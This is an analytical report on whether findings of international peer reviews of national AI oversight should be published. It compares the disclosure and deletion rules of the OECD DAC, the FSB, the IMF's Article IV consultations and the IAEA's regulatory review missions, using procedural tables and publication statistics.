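# Publishing or Withholding the Findings of International Peer Reviews of National AI Oversight

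## What a peer review of national AI oversight is and what could be published

In an international peer review, experts from other states assess one state's laws and authorities. Pagani, in *Peer Review*, a study of the practice at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines it as a methodical examination of a state's performance by other states, meant to help that state make better policy and keep to agreed standards. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, runs dozens of these reviews a year, and other organisations have copied the method. Members take turns reviewing and being reviewed. The OECD considers this perhaps the method's greatest strength, because no government feels singled out when all of them take part.

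A peer review of national AI oversight would examine a country's AI laws and rules, the authorities that apply them, and what those authorities do in practice. Its findings might include gaps in the law, ratings against a standard, recommendations, and practices worth copying. As of December 2026, no international body conducts such reviews. If one began to, its members would have to decide who may read the findings. Organisations that already review states have different rules on this. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) presumes publication but lets the member refuse, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) releases a report unless the host country objects, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, publishes every report it adopts.

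### How it differs from inspection and verification

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) ranks ways of monitoring compliance by how intrusive they are. The least intrusive is for states to report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. Bodies such as the FATF and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) go further and check whether a jurisdiction has adopted the right rules and, in some cases, whether it enforces them. The most intrusive would be for inspectors to enter large data centres, somewhat as IAEA inspectors enter nuclear sites. A peer review of AI oversight falls somewhere in the middle.

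Suppose a country's law requires developers to test, before releasing each new model, how much it would help someone build a biological weapon. An inspector of companies would ask whether a particular developer ran the test and what the results were. Someone verifying a treaty would ask whether the state had kept a specific promise to other states, such as a limit on the size of training runs, and would want measurements that the state could not fake. A peer reviewer would ask whether the regulator can legally demand the test results, whether it employs anyone who understands them, and whether it has ever held up a release because of them.

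Information about a regulator is harder to separate from information about developers once reviewers want proof. A regulator that says it acts on bad test results can prove it only by opening its files, which contain the developer's secrets. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), through which major economies coordinate financial regulation, faces the same difficulty with banks. According to the *Handbook for FSB Peer Reviews* (FSB, 2017), national authorities themselves collect any confidential data on firms, and they pass on the firms' names only when the review requires it. In some countries the authorities may need the firm's consent first.

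### One review, stage by stage

The OECD's *DAC Peer Review Methodology, Updated 2023* (2023) describes the steps of a peer review in detail. The DAC, or Development Assistance Committee, is a group of aid donors that review one another's aid programmes. A review of AI oversight would follow much the same order of work, but the DAC's choices about disclosure are not a template, because aid is less secretive than AI security.

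The reviewed state first writes a self-assessment covering its strengths, the areas where it struggles, and what it has done about the previous review's recommendations. The review team receives this at least eight weeks before its visit. Meanwhile, the team asks the state's partners, which may include charities, companies and other governments, for their views. It then drafts an inception note and agrees with the government on three to five areas to examine. In an AI review, a government could use this step to steer the reviewers away from, for instance, its security services' use of AI. Outsiders could learn a good deal from a record of which topics were dropped.

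Reviewers then gather documents and conduct interviews. The DAC team consists of two officials from each of two reviewing members, plus OECD staff. It normally spends four or five days at the aid ministry or agency, where it also meets auditors, members of parliament, civil society groups, companies and researchers, and typically another three to five days in a country that receives the aid. The FSB relies more on a written questionnaire, which the reviewed authorities have two months to answer, and may ask for copies of laws, supervisory guidance and self-assessments. An AI review would need both methods, because a ministry can send reviewers its laws, but they would have to talk to the regulator's technical staff to find out whether those staff could evaluate a frontier model. At the end of its visit, the DAC team presents its "key impressions" to the officials and hears their response.

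OECD staff then write a draft in consultation with the reviewers. The reviewed state checks it and can have factual errors corrected, and its senior managers discuss the key findings before anyone drafts the recommendations. All DAC members can read the draft three weeks before a half-day meeting in Paris. A state that wants different wording, or that rejects a recommendation, has to say so at that meeting, so that only objections the other members find legitimate will count. A government can still get the draft softened, but the other members will see it do so. After an editing session, the members approve the text in writing and the OECD publishes it.

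Organisations differ in how much control the reviewed state has over the adopted text. At the FSB, no single jurisdiction can block a decision that a clear majority supports, but a dissenting government can state its own view in the report. The OECD revises drafts of its surveys of national economies in consultation with the country under review, and all members of the responsible committee then agree on the final version. A government with more control over the wording has less need to veto publication, so a published report is not necessarily frank.

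The DAC urges the reviewed state to send a "management response" to the recommendations within six months of publication. A senior OECD official returns for a mid-term review two to three years after the Paris meeting.

Each stage produces a document, and the DAC's rules differ between documents. The right-hand column below lists what the equivalent document in an AI oversight review might contain.

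| Document | Who may read it under the DAC's rules | Possible content in an AI review |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Member governments; the public only if the reviewed state agrees | The government's own list of weak points in its AI law and its regulator |
| Inception note | Not the public, although the OECD publishes the chosen focus areas | The agreed scope, and so the topics left out |
| Key impressions | The reviewed state only | First judgements, straight after the interviews |
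| Draft report | The reviewed state, then all DAC members | Findings before the state has argued over them |
| Final report | Everyone | Adopted findings and recommendations |
| Management response | The public, if the reviewed state agrees | Which recommendations the government means to act on |
| Mid-term review | The public, unless the reviewed state specifies otherwise | Which gaps are still open |

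The DAC's publication rules vary by document. It publishes the final report routinely, the self-assessment only with consent, and the mid-term review unless the state objects. The designers of an AI review could likewise set a rule for each document. They would also have to decide whether to publish material outside those documents, such as interview notes and the regulator's own files.

### Confidential to whom

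A finding can have three groups of readers: the reviewed state, the other member states, and the public. Calling a finding "confidential" often leaves unclear which of these groups cannot read it. For example, the DAC classifies a self-assessment as "for official use" and posts it on an internal OECD network, where officials of other member governments can read it but journalists cannot.

Which other governments see a review's findings hardly matters for foreign aid, but for AI it could matter as much as whether the findings are published. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, warn that some countries might treat an international monitoring body as a chance to learn what the most advanced firms in rival states can do. A report that named the laboratories whose security the national regulator has never checked would be useful to a foreign intelligence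 service whether or not it was published. If the review body circulated the report to thirty governments but not to the public, it would keep the findings from criminals and non-member states, which has some value. It would also keep them from the reviewed country's own voters, and probably most of its parliament, while potential rivals among the member states could still read them.

In FSB peer reviews, only members of the review team and designated staff may see confidential information, under an agreement that still binds them after the review ends. The governments that discuss and approve the report therefore work from the team's conclusions and do not automatically see the evidence behind them. An AI review that involved company test results or security arrangements would probably need a similar rule, which would mean asking member states to approve findings they cannot fully check.

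Between full release and full secrecy there are several halfway points already in use:

- The FSB publishes a report immediately after its members approve it, but a reviewed jurisdiction may first ask for the deletion of highly market-sensitive information, such as vulnerabilities in its banking system. The members decide. Political embarrassment is not a ground for deletion, and information that is already public stays in.
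- In reviews under the UN Convention against Corruption, executive summaries come out but the state need not release the full report. The UNCAC Coalition, in its *Paper on good practices of anti corruption monitoring mechanisms* (2026), calls this a low level of transparency compared with other anti-corruption reviews. The coalition campaigns for more openness, so its verdict is no surprise, though the rule it describes is plain enough.
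- ICAO audits national systems for overseeing aviation safety and, as Trager and colleagues note, publishes each state's level of compliance with its standards.

A score, a summary and a redacted report serve different readers. An airline passenger may need only the score, but a legislator who wants to fix the law needs the reasoning behind it.

### What exists for AI in December 2026

Several international exercises come close to a peer review of AI oversight. The OECD.AI Index compares how far countries have put the OECD's AI principles into practice. It relies on indicators and does not involve foreign officials questioning a regulator's staff.

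UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural organisation, offers governments a readiness assessment tied to its 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. The assessment covers a country's laws, economy, education, research, infrastructure and social conditions, and UNESCO publishes country reports with recommendations. This is closer to a review, since it looks at institutions and gives advice. But a government takes part by choice and works on the assessment with UNESCO. Other states do not judge the result, and readiness for AI is a much wider subject than whether a regulator does its job.

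The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, has gone furthest towards a legal duty. Its framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law opened for signature in September 2024 and takes effect only after five signatories, at least three of them Council of Europe members, have ratified it. Each party must report on how it is carrying out the convention within two years of joining, and periodically after that, so no first report could have been due by December 2026. The reports go to a conference of the parties, which decides their format and the procedure. On the scale that Ho and colleagues describe, this is self-reporting, although the conference could later add something more demanding. The convention does not cover national defence, and it lets parties leave out activities that protect national security. These exclusions remove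 much of the material whose publication would be most disputed.

### Proposals for AI, and what they leave open

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than firms. It would examine whether a state had written the international standards into its law and could reliably enforce them, probably by testing results as the FATF does. Participating states would refuse imports whose supply chains included AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also deny those jurisdictions specialised chips.

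Much of the proposal concerns protecting secrets. National regulators would deal with the leading firms so that international staff would see less of what the firms know. For sensitive information that the organisation did need, Trager and colleagues point to the way the IAEA handles national intelligence: non-disclosure agreements, access for a small number of staff, and private briefings for the director general. These measures cover the information the organisation receives, but the proposal sets no rule for publishing its assessments. Enforcement would still require some disclosure. Customs officers cannot turn away goods from uncertified jurisdictions unless they know which jurisdictions those are, and traders would have to know too. In practice, each jurisdiction's certification status would have to be public, though the reasons for refusing a certificate could stay confidential.

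Ho and colleagues describe a governance organisation that would set standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance. They worry about whether states would join. More intrusive monitoring makes agreement harder to reach, and states may fear that international inspections would expose their secrets to adversaries. The researchers think information-security rules could partly ease that fear. They do not discuss who would read the results of monitoring.

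*The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*, by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, comes closest to proposing peer review in the strict sense. It proposes a forum under the G20, the group of the largest economies, in which members would review one another's domestic regulators on the model of the FSB or the FATF. Businesses would withdraw from countries that fell short, or investors would hold back. SCSP does not mention publication, but the scheme could hardly work without it, because investors can react only to findings they can read.

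The same proposal would make large AI companies full voting members of the forum, with the states together holding twice the companies' share of the votes. If the forum circulated draft reports to all its members, as the DAC does, a company could read about weaknesses in its own regulator, and in its competitors' regulators, before the public could. Such a forum would need a separate, smaller group, open only to governments, to receive the drafts.

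In the most recent official initiative, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use the United Kingdom's G20 presidency in 2027 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office listed four guardrails on 30 November in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Two concern disclosure by developers, who should tell governments and the public what they know of the risks and report incidents promptly, and should let independent experts check whether they keep those risks under control. None of the four guardrails provides for outside checks on governments' own regulators, or for publishing the findings. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December, and a compact could still add a review mechanism later.

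Politics may prevent that. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that Washington would press the other members not to establish new AI oversight bodies. Peer review does not require a new body, since the OECD already has the staff and regularly runs peer reviews. But a review that left out the United States would miss the home regulators of several leading developers, and a government that opposes new oversight bodies seems unlikely to volunteer for a review of its own oversight, especially if the findings would be published.

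### What outsiders can already read

Anyone can compare national AI rules using statutes, official strategies and regulators' published guidance, as scholars do, and publish the results without a government's permission. Such a comparison can show that one country requires testing before release and another does not, or that a law names a regulator but gives it no power to fine. A peer review limited to the same documents would carry more official weight and be harder for the reviewed state to ignore, but a diligent reader would learn little new from it.

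Scholars cannot learn from public documents how many of a regulator's technical posts are vacant, unless the regulator discloses it, or how often a developer has ignored a request for information without any consequence. They also cannot interview the official who admits that two ministries each believe the other is responsible for incident reports. Reviewers can learn these things because the reviewed state gives them access. A rule that allowed publication only of what was already public would fully protect that access but give the public almost no new information.

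## Voluntary but presumed publication at the IMF

The IMF monitors its members' economies through Article IV consultations, named after the article of its founding treaty that requires them. Usually once a year, IMF economists visit a country, question officials at its finance ministry and central bank, and write a staff report on its economy and policies. The IMF's Executive Board, whose directors represent the member countries, then discusses the report. This is surveillance rather than peer review, because IMF employees write the findings and other governments only discuss them. As in peer review, though, several governments hold a frank document about one of their number, and someone has to decide whether to publish it.

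The IMF's founding treaty requires a member's consent before the IMF publishes its views on that member. According to the IMF's *2024 Review of the Fund's Transparency Policy and Open Archives Policy* (2024), no comparable financial institution works under such a constraint. The IMF therefore makes publication "voluntary but presumed". The member may refuse, but the IMF encourages it to agree and normally treats silence as agreement.

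IMF members have less say over the text than over its release. Staff show the government only the draft passages that describe its own views, and they may not negotiate the wording. The government may then keep the final text from the public. A donor under review by the DAC, by contrast, helps to shape the draft but has to accept its publication.

### From the Board meeting to publication

When the report goes to the Board, a covering memorandum gives notice that the IMF will publish it promptly after the Board meeting unless the member says otherwise. "Promptly" means within 14 days of the meeting, or within 28 days of the report reaching the Board if that is later. The outcome depends on what the member does before the meeting ends.

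| Member's response by the end of the meeting | What happens next |
|---|---|
| None | The IMF takes this as consent and publishes promptly |
| It asks for more time, or agrees on condition that the IMF accepts certain deletions | The member has 14 days to decide and can ask for an extension to 28. If it is still silent when its time runs out, the IMF publishes as soon as it has settled any outstanding requests for changes |
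| It objects | The IMF does not publish unless the member later changes its mind, and announces that the member has not consented |

This is the "non-objection" procedure, and a member can opt out of it. The IMF's *Key Trends in Implementing the Fund's Transparency Policy* (2026) lists 27 members that had done so as of March 2026, including Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. For these members, the IMF publishes only with their explicit consent. It expects an answer within 14 days, or 28 if it is still considering requests for changes. If a member does not answer, the IMF announces that the member has taken no decision.

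The IMF also aims to put out a press release within two business days of the meeting, giving the Board's assessment and saying whether the member intends to publish the full report. The member can also block the press release, in which case the IMF states only that the Board has discussed the country and whether the member intends to publish the report. A government therefore can't easily hide that it has withheld its report.

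Borrowers have much less freedom to withhold reports. The Managing Director, who heads the IMF, "will generally not recommend" that the Board approve a loan unless the government explicitly consents to publication of the staff report. The same applies to the later reviews that keep a loan programme going. The word "generally" allows exceptions, but in 2023 the IMF published all 81 of its stand-alone lending reports.

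The IMF can override a member's veto on publication when that country's economic troubles endanger others. Doing so takes 70 percent of the total voting power, and the report to the member must concern economic conditions that directly tend to cause a serious imbalance in international payments.

### What a member can have removed or corrected

A member that is willing to publish may still want some passages out. It can ask for a deletion on two grounds:

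- **Market-sensitive material.** This mostly concerns the outlook for exchange rates, interest rates or the financial sector, or whether the state can pay its debts. The material must not already be public, it must matter to markets in the near term, and it must be specific enough "to create a clear risk of triggering a disruptive market reaction".
- **Premature disclosure of policy intentions.** The material must describe a policy that the government means to carry out and has not made public. Early release of the operational details must also "in itself, seriously undermine" the government's ability to carry the policy out.

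A planned devaluation is an obvious candidate for deletion, since anyone who read about it beforehand would sell the currency. Political embarrassment is not a ground for deletion at either the IMF or the FSB. The IMF refuses requests to delete embarrassing passages even when the problem is the phrasing rather than the substance, because it thinks judging tone would be too subjective and would open the report to negotiation.

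The Managing Director decides on requests for deletions. If a request passes either test, the Managing Director can also allow minor rephrasing around the deleted text, and the Board then receives a copy with every change marked and justified. In a serious disagreement, the member or the Managing Director can take the matter to the Board, which must apply the same tests. Nobody had done so by the time of the 2024 review. If the deletions leave a text that would undermine the IMF's overall assessment and credibility, the Managing Director must recommend against publishing it.

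Deletions affect only the public version. The directors, and through them other governments, have already read the full text. This arrangement suits a finance ministry worried about currency traders, but not a government worried about rival members.

Corrections change the report for every reader. The IMF allows them for typing errors, factual mistakes, misstatements of the government's views, and "evident ambiguity", which means a sentence can plausibly be read in more than one way. A correction normally replaces words rather than adding or removing whole sentences, and it can't change staff's own judgements or forecasts. Once the Board has met, the IMF still fixes typing and factual errors, but it makes other corrections only if someone raised them with the Board before its discussion ended, or if the mistake would undermine the value of publishing the report.

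Apart from the two deletion tests, staff also remove information that a government gave them in confidence if it was included in the report by mistake or because the Board needed it. If it was included by mistake, the government has to show that it asked for confidentiality at the time, so that it can't declare an awkward fact confidential afterwards. The IMF counted only three cases in recent years that the ordinary deletion rules did not cover.

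The other kind of deletion is automatic, so nobody has to ask for it or show that publication would do harm. Since 2022, staff have removed certain results of the IMF's debt model from reports on countries that borrow on financial markets, including its assessment of near-term risk and its mechanical signal of whether the debt is sustainable. By May 2024 the IMF had published about 150 assessments using the model, and its staff had found no sign that the missing results were market-sensitive. They still kept the exemption temporarily to gather more experience. A list of automatic deletions for AI reviews would probably be similarly hard to shorten.

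### How the IMF came to presume publication

In the early 1990s the IMF treated its country reports as confidential. In 1999 it began a pilot in which members could volunteer to publish their Article IV reports, and in 2004 it moved from purely voluntary publication to voluntary but presumed publication. In 2009 it added a general commitment to disclosure and changed how members give consent. A stricter rule for borrowers applied only to unusually large loans and one special credit line until 2013, when the IMF extended it to all lending.

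Members came round gradually. Saudi Arabia first let the IMF publish an Article IV report in 2011 and Brazil in 2012, according to the IMF's *2013 Review of the Fund's Transparency Policy* (2013). Five countries (Brunei, Eritrea, Oman, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan) allowed none of their staff reports out between 2009 and 2012. A statistical background paper to the IMF's *2024 Review of the Fund's Transparency Policy and Open Archives Policy* (2024) shows the longer trend:

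| Period | Country reports published | Average delay after the Board meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–08 | 87 percent | 42 days |
| 2009–12 | 92 percent | 33 days |
| 2014–22 | 96 percent | 16 days |

It is hard to say how much of this the rules caused. The 2013 change for borrowers made little difference, since the IMF was already publishing 96 percent of lending reports.

For years the presumption was also weaker in practice than on paper. In 2013 the IMF named its own staff's reluctance to enforce the presumption as the main common reason for delays. Staff could publish when a member said nothing, but they kept asking for explicit consent, and the 2024 review found that they still did. A member that asked for more time also faced no firm deadline, so it could wait indefinitely. Of the reports published between 2018 and 2022 that came out more than 28 days after the Board meeting, about 90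 percent had no outstanding request for changes on day 28. Most were probably delayed only because the government had not yet agreed to publication.

The Board approved reforms in November 2024 largely to fix this. They introduced the 14-day and 28-day deadlines, after which silence counts as consent, and separated the press release from the report so that a delayed report would not hold up the press release. The Board also set a deadline of 28 days after its meeting for requesting changes, and extended the dispute procedure to corrections. Governments gained the right to add their views on a main issue or recommendation if the report omitted those views, provided the additions are brief and use only information available during the consultation. Most of the changes took effect in January 2025.

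The IMF's *The Acting Chair's Summing Up* (2024) records disagreements among the directors. Some objected to press releases that reveal whether a government intends to publish, which they thought inconsistent with voluntary publication. A few wanted to abolish the opt-out and a few others insisted on keeping it; it remained in place. A number asked for looser deadlines to allow for translation, domestic approvals and small administrations. Many wanted more flexibility in how reports present governments' views.

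Directors were also less happy than national authorities with how the IMF handles requests for changes. In surveys for the 2024 review, 96 percent of national authorities thought the IMF applied the rules evenly across countries, while 37 percent of directors thought it did not. The approval rates offer little evidence of uneven treatment, since they were similar for rich and poor countries, and for members and non-members of the G7, a group of large advanced economies.

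The IMF acknowledged that its new deadlines might lead some governments that would have published late to refuse publication instead. A government that refuses can still change its mind later. It is too early to tell how often the deadlines lead to refusals, since the latest published figures cover 2023.

### The figures for 2023

The IMF's May 2026 paper counts how many of the reports the Board discussed in 2023 were published by the end of June 2024. The first column of the table below gives the IMF's headline figures. Two of the rows need careful reading.

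| | All members | Advanced economies | Emerging and developing economies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country staff reports published | 98 percent | 100 percent | 98 percent |
| Average delay | 14 days | 6 days | 16 days |
| Published reports with deletions, leaving out the automatic ones | 15 percent | about 10–13 percent (recalculated) | about 15–16 percent (recalculated) |
| Published reports with deletions, including the automatic ones | 38 percent | 67 percent | 31 percent |
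| Published reports with corrections | 76 percent (but see below) | 97 percent | 57 percent |
| Deletion requests approved, including the automatic ones | 88 percent | 92 percent | 87 percent |
| Correction requests approved | 83 percent | 81 percent | 85 percent |

The IMF states that 2 percent of reports on advanced economies had deletions, compared with 13 percent of reports on other economies. These figures add up to the overall 15 percent, so they must be shares of all 207 published reports rather than of each group's reports. Within each group, roughly one in nine reports on advanced economies and one in six reports on other economies had deletions, which is a much smaller gap than the IMF's figures suggest.

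The IMF's overall figure for reports with corrections, 76 percent, is also inconsistent with its breakdown. If 97 percent of the 39 reports on advanced economies and 57 percent of the 168 others had corrections, the overall share was about 65 percent. That would be a fall from 74 percent in 2022, although the IMF reports a rise.

The IMF attributes the jump in approved deletion requests since 2022 to the automatic deletions, but the approval rate without them also rose, from 39 percent to 75 percent of 137 requests. Governments may have made better requests, or the IMF may have become more lenient. The rise could also be partly noise, since a single report with many rejected requests can lower a year's average, as happened in several earlier years. The IMF usually refused deletions because the passage was too general to disrupt markets in the near term. About half of the refused corrections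 were attempts to improve the presentation, and a third were attempts to extend an argument or add information.

The 98 percent figure somewhat overstates the effect of the presumption, because it includes borrowers, who have little choice. A body that reviewed AI oversight would probably have no loans to withhold, so Article IV reports with no loan attached are a more relevant comparison. The IMF published 108 of those 112 reports, or 96 percent.

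IMF members have been warier of publishing documents that resemble a review of a regulator more closely than an Article IV report does. Financial stability assessments examine a country's financial system and how well the authorities supervise it. The IMF published 86 percent of them between 2014 and 2022, with a low of 69 percent in 2017. The IMF and its partner bodies also write reports on whether countries observe international standards and codes, such as those against money laundering. Of these, 47 percent were published in 2009–12 and 84 percent in 2014–22. The Board sees only 4 to 16 stability assessments a year, so one refusal can change their annual publication rate substantially. But it received more than 50 standards reports a year in 2009–12, so small numbers do not explain the 47 percent rate. The publication rate for a new AI review may therefore start below 98 percent.

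### Who refuses, and who delays

In June 2024, five members still had at least one unpublished Article IV report or financial assessment from 2023: Bahrain, Djibouti, El Salvador, Panama and Zimbabwe. Only Bahrain and Panama are on the list of members that insist on explicit consent, so a member can avoid publication without being on that list.

Refusals are concentrated in a few countries. Between 2014 and 2022, 65 of 1,628 country reports stayed unpublished, and 11 countries accounted for 41 of them. Antigua and Barbuda, Bahrain, Brunei, Oman and Turkmenistan refused most often. Advanced economies published all of their reports.

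Few governments refused publication because the IMF would not delete something dangerous. The IMF found that for 78 percent of the unpublished reports, the government had requested no changes or the IMF had granted all its requests. Only three reports had a rejected deletion. Feedback from members suggests that political sensitivity may explain some refusals, and the deletion tests deliberately do not protect politically sensitive material. More generous redaction would therefore persuade few of these governments to publish unless it also covered politically embarrassing material.

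A report can still go unpublished if the IMF refuses a government's request to change it. Over the same years, members made 11,502 requests for changes and took about 25 disputes over them to IMF management. Management upheld the rejection in 13 cases, and 4 of those reports stayed unpublished, compared with 4 percent of country reports overall. The IMF published the report in all 11 cases where the member got its change or a compromise. These numbers are small, but they show how governments can use a veto over publication to influence the text.

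The publication rate also leaves out countries whose reports never reached the Board. Turkmenistan and Eritrea appear neither among the members that published everything in 2023 nor among those that withheld something. When a consultation is badly overdue, staff may brief the Board informally instead, and the IMF does not presume publication of the briefing documents. A consultation can stall for reasons unrelated to secrecy, such as a war, but a government that wants no published findings could also put off the review without lowering the publication rate.

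Reports released late still count as published. In 2023, 54 members had a report that took more than 14 days to be published, and 17 of them had one that took more than 28. Türkiye's took 212 days, Saint Lucia's 196, Kiribati's 154 and the United Arab Emirates' 152. Of these four countries, only the United Arab Emirates insists on explicit consent. The new deadlines should prevent most such delays for countries under the non-objection procedure, but they do not bind the 27 that have opted out. A seven-month delay is awkward for an economic forecast, and it could leave a review of AI oversight describing a regulator's grasp of models that developers had since replaced.

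A member's refusal to publish a report appears to delay its release by only three years, unless the IMF has classified the report in a way that prevents automatic release. Under its Open Archives Policy, the IMF opens most Board documents to the public after three years, with no exception for reports that a member refused to publish. It releases the minutes of meetings about lending after five years, and internal memoranda, emails and transcripts of informal Board meetings after 20.

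In 2024, the IMF declined to shorten the three-year and five-year periods, partly because directors might speak less candidly if their discussions soon became public. It also kept the 20-year wait for documents about weaknesses in its own cyber and physical security because it saw no obvious benefit in releasing them earlier.

### Whether published reports have been softened

A country can publish every report and still delete the most awkward passages. After the 2008 financial crisis, deletions appeared in about 21 percent of reports published in 2009–12, up from around 10 percent before, mainly because governments wanted passages about their banks removed. Advanced economies published all their reports in those years, but about 35 percent of those reports had deletions. Among their stand-alone lending reports, the share was 58 percent, with all the deletions in reports on Greece, Ireland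 and Portugal. Some of the deletions may well have prevented bank runs. But the advanced economies' publication rate, which stayed at 100 percent, did not show that the public was seeing less of the reports when it had most reason to read them.

Outsiders have trouble finding out which reports the IMF has deleted material from. Its Board receives an annual list of every request for changes, by country, with outcomes, while the public gets statistics by region and type of report. In 2013 the IMF named the reports with the most deletions in the previous year, led by a set of loan reviews for Antigua and Barbuda, but the 2026 paper has no such list.

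IMF staff re-examined a fifth of the deletions and ambiguity corrections requested in 2019, 2021 and 2022 to check whether they had applied the tests properly. They concluded that they should have rejected two of the deletions (about 5 percent of those in the sample) and four of the corrections (about 1 percent). The result is reassuring, although the staff were assessing their own work.

The approval rates do not count every change that governments request. About 70 percent of mission chiefs, the officials who lead the country teams, told the IMF that they pass on all or nearly all requests. The rest first remove those they think the rules do not allow. The share of requests that fail may therefore be higher than the rates suggest.

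Most mission chiefs believed that looser rules would make unreasonable requests harder to resist and lead to less candid reports. About 40 percent of directors thought that the existing rules already protected staff independence too much. Counts of deletions and corrections cannot test either view, because they cover only changes made after the report reaches the Board. If an economist leaves out a blunt sentence because the finance minister will see it in the newspapers, the omission is not counted.

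## Release unless the host objects at the IAEA

The IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) is the closest existing model for a review of AI oversight because it reviews regulators, whereas the IMF reports on whole economies. Experienced nuclear regulators from several countries visit another country's regulator and compare its work with the IAEA's safety standards. They look at whether the law makes the regulator independent, whether it has enough competent staff, and how it licenses and inspects the organisations it oversees. They do not judge whether any particular reactor is safe. The IAEA carried out 149 IRRS missions between 2006 and 2024, according to its *IRRS home* page.

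An IRRS team works from a detailed, internationally agreed standard. Its core document alone contains 36 requirements, and every recommendation must cite the IAEA requirement it is based on. Reviewers of AI oversight would at first have only general principles to cite, so a government that disliked a published finding could more easily dismiss it as the reviewers' opinion.

### From invitation to final report

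The IAEA can suggest a mission, but the government must request it, usually two to three years ahead. The host then assesses itself, which usually takes more than nine months. Its officials answer questions based on the safety standards, attach evidence, identify shortcomings and draft an action plan. Six to nine months before the visit, the host and the IAEA agree on the scope. Under the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Guidelines* (2013), preparation also includes identifying information that must stay confidential, so the host can raise concerns about secrecy before the reviewers write their findings.

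The visit lasts 9 to 15 days. The team typically has 12 to 21 members, drawn from IAEA staff and other countries' regulators. The IAEA selects them in consultation with the host, and nobody from the host country may serve. The reviewers read documents, interview officials and watch inspectors at work in licensed facilities. They also interview the companies, preferably without the regulator in the room, so that people speak frankly. Reviewers of AI oversight could likewise watch a regulator's staff question a developer about its safety tests, then ask the developer in private how searching the questions usually are.

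The review team makes a recommendation when the country falls short of an IAEA safety requirement, and a suggestion when the country may already comply but could do better. It can also record a good practice, which is something clearly better than reviewers usually see that other regulators may want to copy.

The host sees the findings as they develop. The IAEA expects the host's liaison officer to attend the team's daily meetings, and the host reads the draft before the team leaves. During an October 2017 visit to France, the host read the draft, submitted written comments and discussed them with the team before the closing meeting, according to the timetable in *IRRS follow-up mission to France* from ASNR, the French nuclear regulator.

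After the visit, the host can send further comments on factual accuracy only, and the IAEA aims to issue the final report within two months of receiving them. The IAEA says findings do not usually change at this stage. The 2013 guidelines are less clear about who decides the final text, because they limit the host to factual comments but also require the team leader to explain that both the host and the IAEA must approve the final report. A host that could refuse approval would have power over the report's wording as well as its publication.

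### The 90-day rule

Under the 2013 guidelines, the final report then goes through these steps:

1. The IAEA sends the report to the host government. The date of its covering letter starts a 90-day clock.
2. At first, only the host's authorities, the review team and the responsible IAEA staff may read the report. The host may pass it on to anyone it likes.
3. The IAEA encourages the host to publish the report itself.
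4. If the host has not done so after 90 days, the IAEA publishes the report, unless the host has specifically asked to keep it restricted.
5. If the host has asked, the report stays restricted. The guidelines do not require the host to give a reason, and they set no date on which the restriction ends.

A host government can therefore consent to publication by never answering the covering letter, and it has to act only if it wants the report kept secret. Publication may still need approval within the government, though. World Nuclear News' *IAEA completes first full-scope IRRS mission to the UK* (2019) reported that after a mission ended on 25 October 2019, the United Kingdom planned to publish the report the following February or March, "subject to ministerial agreement".

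The IMF's non-objection procedure also treats silence as consent, but the IMF announces refusals and normally releases the report after three years anyway. The IAEA guidelines provide for neither an announcement nor a later release. A journalist who cannot find an IRRS report may be unable to tell whether the host objected or the report is late.

The guidelines also have no equivalent of the IMF's tests for deleting a sensitive passage from the public version. Formally, the host must release the whole report or none of it. A government worried about a single paragraph therefore has a strong reason to get that paragraph removed from the draft. If it fails, it can withhold the whole report, including the many harmless findings.

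The IAEA does not circulate a restricted IRRS report to its members, so fewer governments read it than read an unpublished IMF report or a DAC draft. That would appeal to a state that fears its rivals. But many of the reviewers work for foreign regulators, so people abroad still see even a restricted report. In a review of AI oversight, a government with secrets to protect would probably care about the reviewers' nationalities at least as much as about the publication rule.

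The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Guidelines* (2018) replaced the 2013 edition. The service's web page now says only that countries are "encouraged" to publish, and doesn't mention 90 days or automatic release. The IAEA may have kept the rule and left it off this summary page. If countries are only encouraged to publish, a report would stay restricted whenever a government did nothing.

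### How many reports are public

The IAEA's *Peer Review and Advisory Services Calendar* lists missions with their dates and links to any public reports. The table below covers 13 periods of the calendar between late 2013 and mid-2025, most of them a few weeks or months long. For comparison, it includes Operational Safety Review Teams (OSARTs), which examine nuclear power plants and closely related organisations under the IAEA's *OSART Guidelines* (2022).

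| Type of mission | Listed | With a public report | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRRS, first visit | 11 | 11 | Belarus 2016, Denmark 2021, Saudi Arabia 2023 |
| IRRS, follow-up | 8 | 8 | United States 2014, Cameroon 2021, Spain 2025 |
| OSART, first visit | 8 | 5 | Report: Kalinin (Russia) 2021, Heysham 2 (UK) 2023. No report: Temelin (Czech Republic) 2024 |
| OSART, follow-up | 11 | 0 | No report: Paks (Hungary) 2016, Belleville (France) 2023, Wolf Creek (US) 2024 |

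All 19 IRRS missions in the sample have a public report. The hosts include Belarus, Cameroon, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, so openness is not confined to rich democracies. But the sample covers only about one in eight of the missions up to 2024, and the calendar appears to be incomplete. An IRRS team visited the United Kingdom in January 2024, yet the IAEA's entries for that winter still did not include the visit in the middle of the year. A 2025 mission to Thailand, pictured in the IAEA's *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025), is also missing from the calendar's entries for the first half of that year. If the IAEA adds an IRRS mission to the calendar only once its report is public, every listed mission will have a report however many hosts refuse. The sample therefore cannot show how often governments refuse publication.

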